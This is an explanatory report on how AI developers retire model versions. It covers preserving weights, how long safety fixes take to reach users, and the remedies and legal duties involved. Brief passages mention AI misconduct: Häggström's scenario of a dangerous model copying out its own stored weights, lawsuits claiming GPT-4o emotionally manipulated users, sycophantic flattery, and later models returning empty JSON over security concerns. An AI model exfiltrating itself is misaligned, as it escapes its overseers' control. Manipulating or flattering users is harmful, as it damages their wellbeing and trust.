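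Wu's figures describe committed campaigners, with about ten posts per account, not GPT-4o users in general. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories. Wu has so far checked its sorting of the reasons against other models and one human coder, on a sample of 200 posts, but has not checked its sorting of the demands this way.

In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. According to ITHome, the coalition pointed out that in August 2024 OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings predate the requested version by seven months and do not cover flattery or emotional dependence. Several lawsuits against OpenAI claim that GPT-4o harmed users by manipulating their emotions in long conversations.

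Publishing the weights would also be irreversible. OpenAI could route a sensitive conversation in ChatGPT to another model, but it could not do that in a companion app running on somebody else's computer. Mowshowitz opposes publishing Anthropic's retired models because it would give away trade secrets. The GPT-4o coalition's fallback request, a promise not to delete the weights, would expose nobody to the model.

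### Studying faults in old models

Old weights can make later models safer if researchers can run them. When a new model shows a fault, researchers can ask earlier versions the same questions to find out when the fault first appeared. They can also check whether a new safety test would have caught a known failure. For example, if OpenAI kept the weights of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it can check whether its current tests would have blocked that update.

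Outside researchers cannot do this with a model that the developer only stores. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat Evertz and colleagues' secret-key test in full. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. It counted 69 papers that used Grok 3, which xAI retired an average of 184 days after the papers came out. For the 67 papers that used Claude 2, the average was 213 days. A doctor who reads such a paper a year later cannot check its results on the model that produced them.

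Some researchers plan around retirement. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a collection of English and Czech texts written by language models. The project generally samples models behind an API while they are still available and leaves open-weight models for later, because anyone can archive those in full. It missed the original 2020 version of GPT-3, which the paper describes as "probably lost forever". OpenAI may still have the weights, but linguists cannot prompt the model.

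Tessera and Janus doubt that developers will do enough of this research themselves, since competition leaves them little time for old models and some findings could be embarrassing. Access on request, as for Opus 3, partly addresses this concern because outsiders can study the model without it remaining the default in thousands of applications. If a model has a known fault, a developer could allow access for research but not for public products. Anthropic has announced no such restriction for Opus 3.

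### Weights that may be too dangerous to keep

Häggström mainly objects to storing the weights at all. Developers often discover new abilities in a model months after its release, and he imagines one that turns out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The developer would have to switch it off quickly, but if the weights remained in storage, an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. Häggström thinks Anthropic should then break its promise, and because he finds the scenario plausible, he thinks it should not have made the promise.

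Anthropic's commitment contains no exception for a dangerous model. The objection that preserved weights could be stolen is strongest for a model far ahead of anything others can obtain, and it weakens once competitors or open-weight models catch up, because a thief would then gain little.

Deletion also has drawbacks, especially when the danger is disputed. Anthropic could not have restored Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 if it had destroyed the weights when it suspended the model. As a compromise, a reader of Häggström's post suggested that the developer move the weights to a secure site with no network connection, let safety researchers study them for a fixed period and then delete them. This would allow some research and limit the time in which anyone could steal the weights, but Anthropic would still have to add an exception to its promise.

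### Downloaded copies

People who have downloaded an open-weight model can run it for as long as they have suitable hardware, even if the companies that host it stop offering it. They need no promise from the developer, and researchers can return to the exact weights years later. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* lists no retirement date for open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 (193 papers), Llama 3 (153) and Llama 2 (133).

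Faults in downloaded weights are just as permanent. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it cannot put a new classifier in front of the old copies or email their owners a retirement deadline. Each owner has to hear about the new version and decide to download it.

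## How long a fix in the weights takes to reach use

Unlike a downloaded model, a hosted model has a retirement date, so anyone can work out the longest time that old weights will stay in service after a better version appears. The typical time is harder to know because it depends on how many customers switch before that date.

### The calculation

Let day 0 be the day on which the developer releases the fixed version, and let *T* be the number of days from then until it stops serving the old one. Take the traffic of both versions together, and let *s*(*t*) be the share that still goes to the old version on day *t*. Residual exposure, *E*, is the sum of these daily shares:

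*E* = *s*(0) + *s*(1) + … + *s*(*T* − 1)

*E* is measured in days of full traffic, so ten days with all traffic on the old version add 10 to *E*, as do twenty days with half of it. If total traffic stays constant and nobody goes back to the old version, *E* is also the average delay of the fix in days. Individual delays can differ widely from this average. If half the traffic moves on day 0 and the rest on day *T*, the average delay is *T*/2, though none of the traffic waits exactly that long.

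*T* = *A* + *N*, where *A* is the number of days before the developer announces the deprecation and *N* is the number of days of notice. Customers have no deadline during *A* and may not know that one is coming.

The share *s*(*t*) can fall just because total traffic grows, so a developer that wants to know how many people a fault reaches should add up requests instead of shares.

### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

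OpenAI released GPT-5.1 to API customers on 13 November 2025, the date of its *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February 2026, according to the model's page on the site of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. The other dates come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's deprecation pages.

| | `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
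| Successor released | 13 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Deprecation announced | 11 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Planned end of service | 11 December 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Days before the announcement (*A*) | 210 | 225 |
| Days of notice (*N*) | 183 | 61 |
| Total (*T*) | 393 | 286 |

Anthropic gave a third as much notice of retirement as OpenAI, but its customers could still use the old weights for 286 days, almost three quarters as long as OpenAI's customers could. Most of those 286 days passed before Anthropic announced the retirement.

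Neither company publishes *s*(*t*) for any model. The next table shows residual exposure under four assumptions about how customers behave.

| Assumption | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves before the end of service | 393 | 286 |
| Nobody moves before the announcement; some then move during the notice period | 362 | 283 |
| Half the traffic moves on day 0, and the rest stays to the end | 196.5 | 143 |
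| 80% of traffic drains away, halving every 20 days; 20% stays to the end | 102 | 81 |

The second row uses Kim's estimated late shares, 66% for OpenAI and 89% for Anthropic, and spreads the remaining migrations evenly over the notice period. Kim counted projects, not traffic, so the figures are rough. They still show that migration during the notice period reduces exposure only a little, by about 31 days for GPT-5 and 3 days for Sonnet 4.5.

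In the last row, the customers who stay to the end account for about three quarters of the exposure. For GPT-5, cutting their share from 20% to 10% would reduce exposure by about 36 days, while making the other customers leave twice as fast would reduce it by about 12 days. Programming tools may resemble the last row, since much of their traffic on OpenRouter moved within weeks of a release. Neglected applications are closer to the first two rows.

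Other sellers keep some model versions available for longer than the developer does. Microsoft planned to serve the same GPT-5 snapshot until 6 February 2027, 450 days after the release of GPT-5.1. AWS will serve Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, 415 days after the release of Sonnet 4.6. If 30% of Sonnet 4.5's traffic ran on Bedrock and no users switched before the retirement dates, the average delay would rise from 286 days to about 325.

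### When the successor is not the fix

These figures assume that the successor model contains the fix, which may not be true. Anthropic reported that its safety tests showed Sonnet 4.6 "to be as safe as, or safer than, our other recent Claude models" (quoted in Help Net Security, *Claude Sonnet 4.6 launches with improved coding and expanded developer tools*, 2026). This statement would be true even if Sonnet 4.6 were no safer than the others, and it covers many kinds of behaviour in one judgement. Independent tests of successive versions also give mixed results.

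The delay is shorter if the relevant training first appeared in a later model. By the dates in Microsoft's list, a customer on the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 could lack anything new in GPT-5.2 for up to 365 days, in GPT-5.4 for up to 281 days and in GPT-5.5 for up to 231 days. A customer who waits for the shutdown and then moves to the recommended replacement gets all of these changes at once.

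Microsoft's list also contains a case that comes closer to a real fix. It shows two versions of `gpt-5-chat`, the chat model, dated 7 August and 3 October 2025. On the second date, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users the GPT-5 Instant that it had retrained to recognise distress. The list does not describe how the versions differ, but the October one probably contains that retraining. The dates also match for GPT-5.2, whose second chat version is dated 10 February 2026, the day OpenAI moved its own GPT-5.2 chat name.

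Microsoft planned to retire both versions of `gpt-5-chat` on 29 June 2026. A customer who stayed on the August version could therefore have gone without the retraining for up to 269 days, even though a newer version had the same model name. Few people may have been affected, because Microsoft classed the model as a preview and advises against using previews in production.

### Apps and filters are faster

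In a developer's own app, the delay for most users can be close to zero. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* announced on release day that the model was the new default for claude.ai users on the Free and Pro plans. The delay can be a little longer for smaller models. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026 and planned a switch on 29 October, 22 days later, for people who still had Haiku 4.5 selected, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *Anthropic 宣布 10 月 29 日从模型选项中移除 Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026). That switch did not apply to API customers or to companies on the Team and Enterprise plans.

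The two groups can even use the same program. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming agent, for people who sign in with a subscription, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Anyone with an API key could keep using the model. On 1 December, GPT-5.5 still had no shutdown date in the API, according to TecAdmin.

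An external safeguard can reach old versions without moving anyone. Suppose that a developer needs *D* days after the fixed model's release to build a classifier, that it places the classifier in front of every version it hosts, and that the classifier stops a share *r* of the harmful answers. If nobody migrates early, the exposure that remains is:

*D* + (1 − *r*) × (*T* − *D*)

Anthropic took about two weeks to train the classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return, and reported that it blocks the known technique more than 99% of the time. With *D* = 14 and *r* = 0.99, exposure falls from 393 days to about 18 for GPT-5 and from 286 to about 17 for Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that caught only 60% of harmful answers would still cut GPT-5's exposure to about 166 days, less than if half the traffic had moved to the new model on day 0.

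The result depends on *r*, which is close to zero for sycophancy because a filter can hardly catch it, so nearly all of the 393 days remain. The calculation leaves out harmless requests that the classifier blocks, and it assumes that the developer can apply the classifier to every copy of the model. Anthropic lists Bedrock and Google Cloud as platforms that its partners operate, so adding a safeguard there may require the partners' cooperation.

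### Why longer notice is a mixed blessing

Kim recommends longer notice, having found that notice length was more clearly linked to whether applications break than any other policy a developer controls. Kim also argues that a longer period does the developer little harm, since only 8% of applications move to a competitor. Across the 13 retirements Kim compared, longer notice correlated moderately with fewer late migrations, though the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (a rank correlation of −0.53, *p* = 0.06).

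That argument covers outages but not what the old model does while it is still running. If OpenAI had given GPT-5 a year's notice from 11 June 2026, the maximum exposure would have been 575 days instead of 393. Fewer applications would probably have failed, but their users would have stayed on the August 2025 weights for another six months.

An outage also does harm. A broken study app can't give bad advice to a distressed pupil, but it can't help with homework or anything else, and Kim's data suggest that repairs often take weeks. An outage may be better than keeping the old weights in use if the model gives dangerous answers to ordinary users, but probably not if it is only slightly too agreeable.

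### Six remedies

The next table applies six possible changes to the two examples. Except where noted, it assumes that customers who have a choice wait until the last possible day.

| Change | GPT-5 (days) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (days) | Customer's consent | Main cause of breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 286 | Customer chooses the date | Missed shutdown |
| Deprecation on the day the successor comes out, with the same notice | 183 | 61 | Customer chooses the date, within a shorter period | More frequent migrations |
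| Notice cut to 30 days for safety | 240 | 255 | Little time to choose | More missed shutdowns |
| Automatic update after 14 days; one in five opts out | 90 | 68 | Assumed, with a right to refuse | Untested answers, rejected settings |
| New weights behind the old name | 0 | 0 | None | Untested answers, no way back |
| Shutdown date in the API, and everyone acts on it when it appears | 210 | 225 | Full | Very little |
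| Old version closed to new customers | 393 | 286 | Full for existing customers | New projects fail |

If OpenAI had deprecated GPT-5 on the day it released GPT-5.1 and given the same notice, the snapshot would have shut down on 15 May 2026. Announcing sooner can also give customers more notice while still shortening the delay. A full year's notice from the release of GPT-5.1 would have been twice what customers got, and the snapshot would still have shut down 28 days earlier. Six months' notice from the release of Sonnet 4.6 would have been about three times what Anthropic gave, and would have cut the maximum exposure by 105 days.

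The developer would have to commit to a retirement date before it knew how the successor behaved in wide use, and some successors turn out worse. If it postponed the date whenever that happened, customers might stop taking such dates seriously, as they may have done with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Customers would also have to migrate more often under this schedule, which would have made GPT-5 available for 281 days in total instead of 491.

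Microsoft says it sets a generally available model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and does not extend it. Customers can plan around that date, but it stays the same however soon a safer model comes out. Microsoft names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement because, it says, an earlier choice might no longer be the best model by then. Customers can therefore know the retirement date for up to 15 months before they know the replacement.

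Shortening the notice period alone does little when most of the delay comes before the announcement. Giving 30 days' notice instead of 61 would shorten the delay for Sonnet 4.5's users by 31 days out of 286. If the developer also announced the retirement two weeks after releasing the fix, the total delay would be 44 days for either model. This would cause outages for customers, since Anthropic's two-month notice periods already leave most of Kim's projects late. The method suits severe faults that nobody can filter, but using it for mild ones would break many applications for a small gain.

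Updating models by default reaches the customers who have forgotten which model they use, who contribute most to exposure. Customers who pinned a version on purpose can keep it if they have a right to refuse updates. Both groups send the same kind of request, but only those who pinned on purpose are likely to change a setting. Microsoft's upgrade settings partly work this way, although a GPT-5 deployment has no newer version under the same name to move to.

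A new model may not accept requests that worked on the old one. According to Anthropic, requests with a non-default `temperature` fail on Claude 4.7 and later models. A program that sets a non-default `temperature` for Sonnet 4.5 would therefore get errors if Anthropic sent its requests to Sonnet 5.5, the recommended replacement. GPT-5 accepted a reasoning effort of `minimal`, but TecAdmin's lists for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do not include that value. GPT-6.2 Sol also does not accept `none`, the nearest alternative.

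Price is another reason to ask customers before updating their model. By December 2026, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Terra as the replacement for GPT-5 mini. Terra costs $1.00 per million input tokens and $5.00 per million output tokens, compared with $0.25 and $2.00 for GPT-5 mini, so an automatic update would multiply some customers' bills. Anthropic kept the price the same from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, so that update didn't have this problem.

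Customers may have little chance to test a new model before an automatic upgrade. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o for its Standard deployments, which process data in one region, and moved the customers to GPT-5.1. No region had offered GPT-5.1 as a Standard deployment until Microsoft added it to eight regions as part of the upgrade, so customers could have tried it beforehand only on another type of deployment. The update was not quick either, since GPT-5.1 was already 138 days old.

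Chishti and colleagues propose that the customer control the adoption of model updates. The customer writes down what the application must do, groups tests by risk and blocks any update that misses a threshold. Their example for a programming assistant requires a pass rate above 95% on database code, correct formatting in every reply and no security violations. This guards well against bad updates but does nothing to speed up good ones. A safer model that fails a formatting test can't be adopted until somebody adapts the prompt.

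A developer could retrain a snapshot and serve the result under the same dated identifier. This would be the fastest way to deliver a fix, and it would give the customer the least say. It would also break a promise that customers rely on. Microsoft says of generally available models that "weights and APIs are fixed", and Anthropic makes a similar commitment.

In a small test of Claude models by Chishti and colleagues, authentication and database code stayed stable from version to version, but replies in JSON, a structured data format, did not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra objects, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list. For a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, but three later models returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Each change came with a new model name. If the name had stayed the same, a customer would have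 had no obvious cause to look for and no earlier version to return to.

A developer can keep much of the speed without these drawbacks by releasing the corrected weights as a new snapshot under the same general name and then moving the alias to it. OpenAI did this with its text-to-speech model, and Microsoft seems, from its list, to have offered the October version of `gpt-5-chat` in a similar way. Only customers who call the alias or accept updates get the fix, but customers who pinned an earlier snapshot know that the version they tested is still running.

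OpenAI's model list includes a `shutdown_date` field, AWS returns each model's state for the Region in question, and Microsoft publishes the state and dates through its own API. A program can read all of these and warn its owner, but Microsoft's labels are easy to misread. A model listed as "deprecated" in Microsoft's documentation still works and appears in the API as `Deprecating`. The API value `Deprecated` means that the model has already stopped working, so a script that checks only for that value would warn its owner too late.

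Kim suggests that developers put a warning in every response from a deprecated model, so that the notice reaches the running program as well as an inbox. Kim also suggests that programmers set their build system to compare the model names in their code with the official lists and to fail the build when a shutdown is near. Kim believes this check would have prevented most of the late migrations in the study.

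Neither idea affects the time before the announcement, so even if every customer responded at once, exposure would still have lasted 210 days for GPT-5 and 225 days for Sonnet 4.5. A field that marked a version as having a known safety fault and named a version that corrects it could start the process on day 0. The fields that OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS document contain states and dates, but have no place to record a safety fault.

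Closing an old version to new customers stops it from gaining applications but doesn't move existing ones to a newer version. Microsoft does this 12 months after launch, which for GPT-5 would be 267 days after GPT-5.1 came out. Closing the old version on the day a fixed one comes out would not affect existing customers and would stop new products from starting with a known fault.

Microsoft decides who counts as a new customer by subscription, so a company that opens a new subscription for a rebuilt product cannot use the old version there, even if it has used that version for a year under another subscription. Google's restriction of the Gemini 2.5 models confused customers who had planned around a published shutdown date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people reported error messages that the model was no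 longer available, and one said that a bachelor's thesis depended on free access to it. Users in another thread, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, asked Google to keep the model or explain how to get the same quality from newer ones. People with problems are more likely to post in such threads, so they don't show how many customers the restriction affected.

Two of these changes work well together. Suppose OpenAI had deprecated GPT-5 on the day GPT-5.1 came out, kept its 183 days' notice, and moved customers automatically after 14 days unless they refused. If one in five had refused and stayed to the end, the exposure would have been about 48 days instead of 393. Customers who had tested the old version would have kept it for six months, while those who had never thought about it would have moved within two weeks. Some applications moved automatically would have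 broken, but in Kim's data many such applications broke at the shutdown anyway.

### Duties towards customers on old versions

Sellers' retirement policies mostly commit them to keeping old versions running. OpenAI and Anthropic promise minimum notice periods, and Microsoft notifies customers at least 60 days before it retires a generally available model. None of these policies requires the seller to tell customers about a known safety weakness in a version still in service, or to retire that version because a safer one exists.

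Microsoft's safety clause, like OpenAI's, gives the seller a right to act but no duty to do so. Microsoft "reserves the right to invoke an emergency retirement with shortened notice" if a model has compliance or security problems. Customers could not use either clause to demand the withdrawal of an unsafe version.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's retirement policies both mention compliance, so the companies evidently expect that a legal requirement could end a model early. Neither policy names a law that requires a seller to repair or withdraw an older version, but such a law may still exist, since a retirement policy would not normally list one. The US government's order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned newly released models, not older versions.
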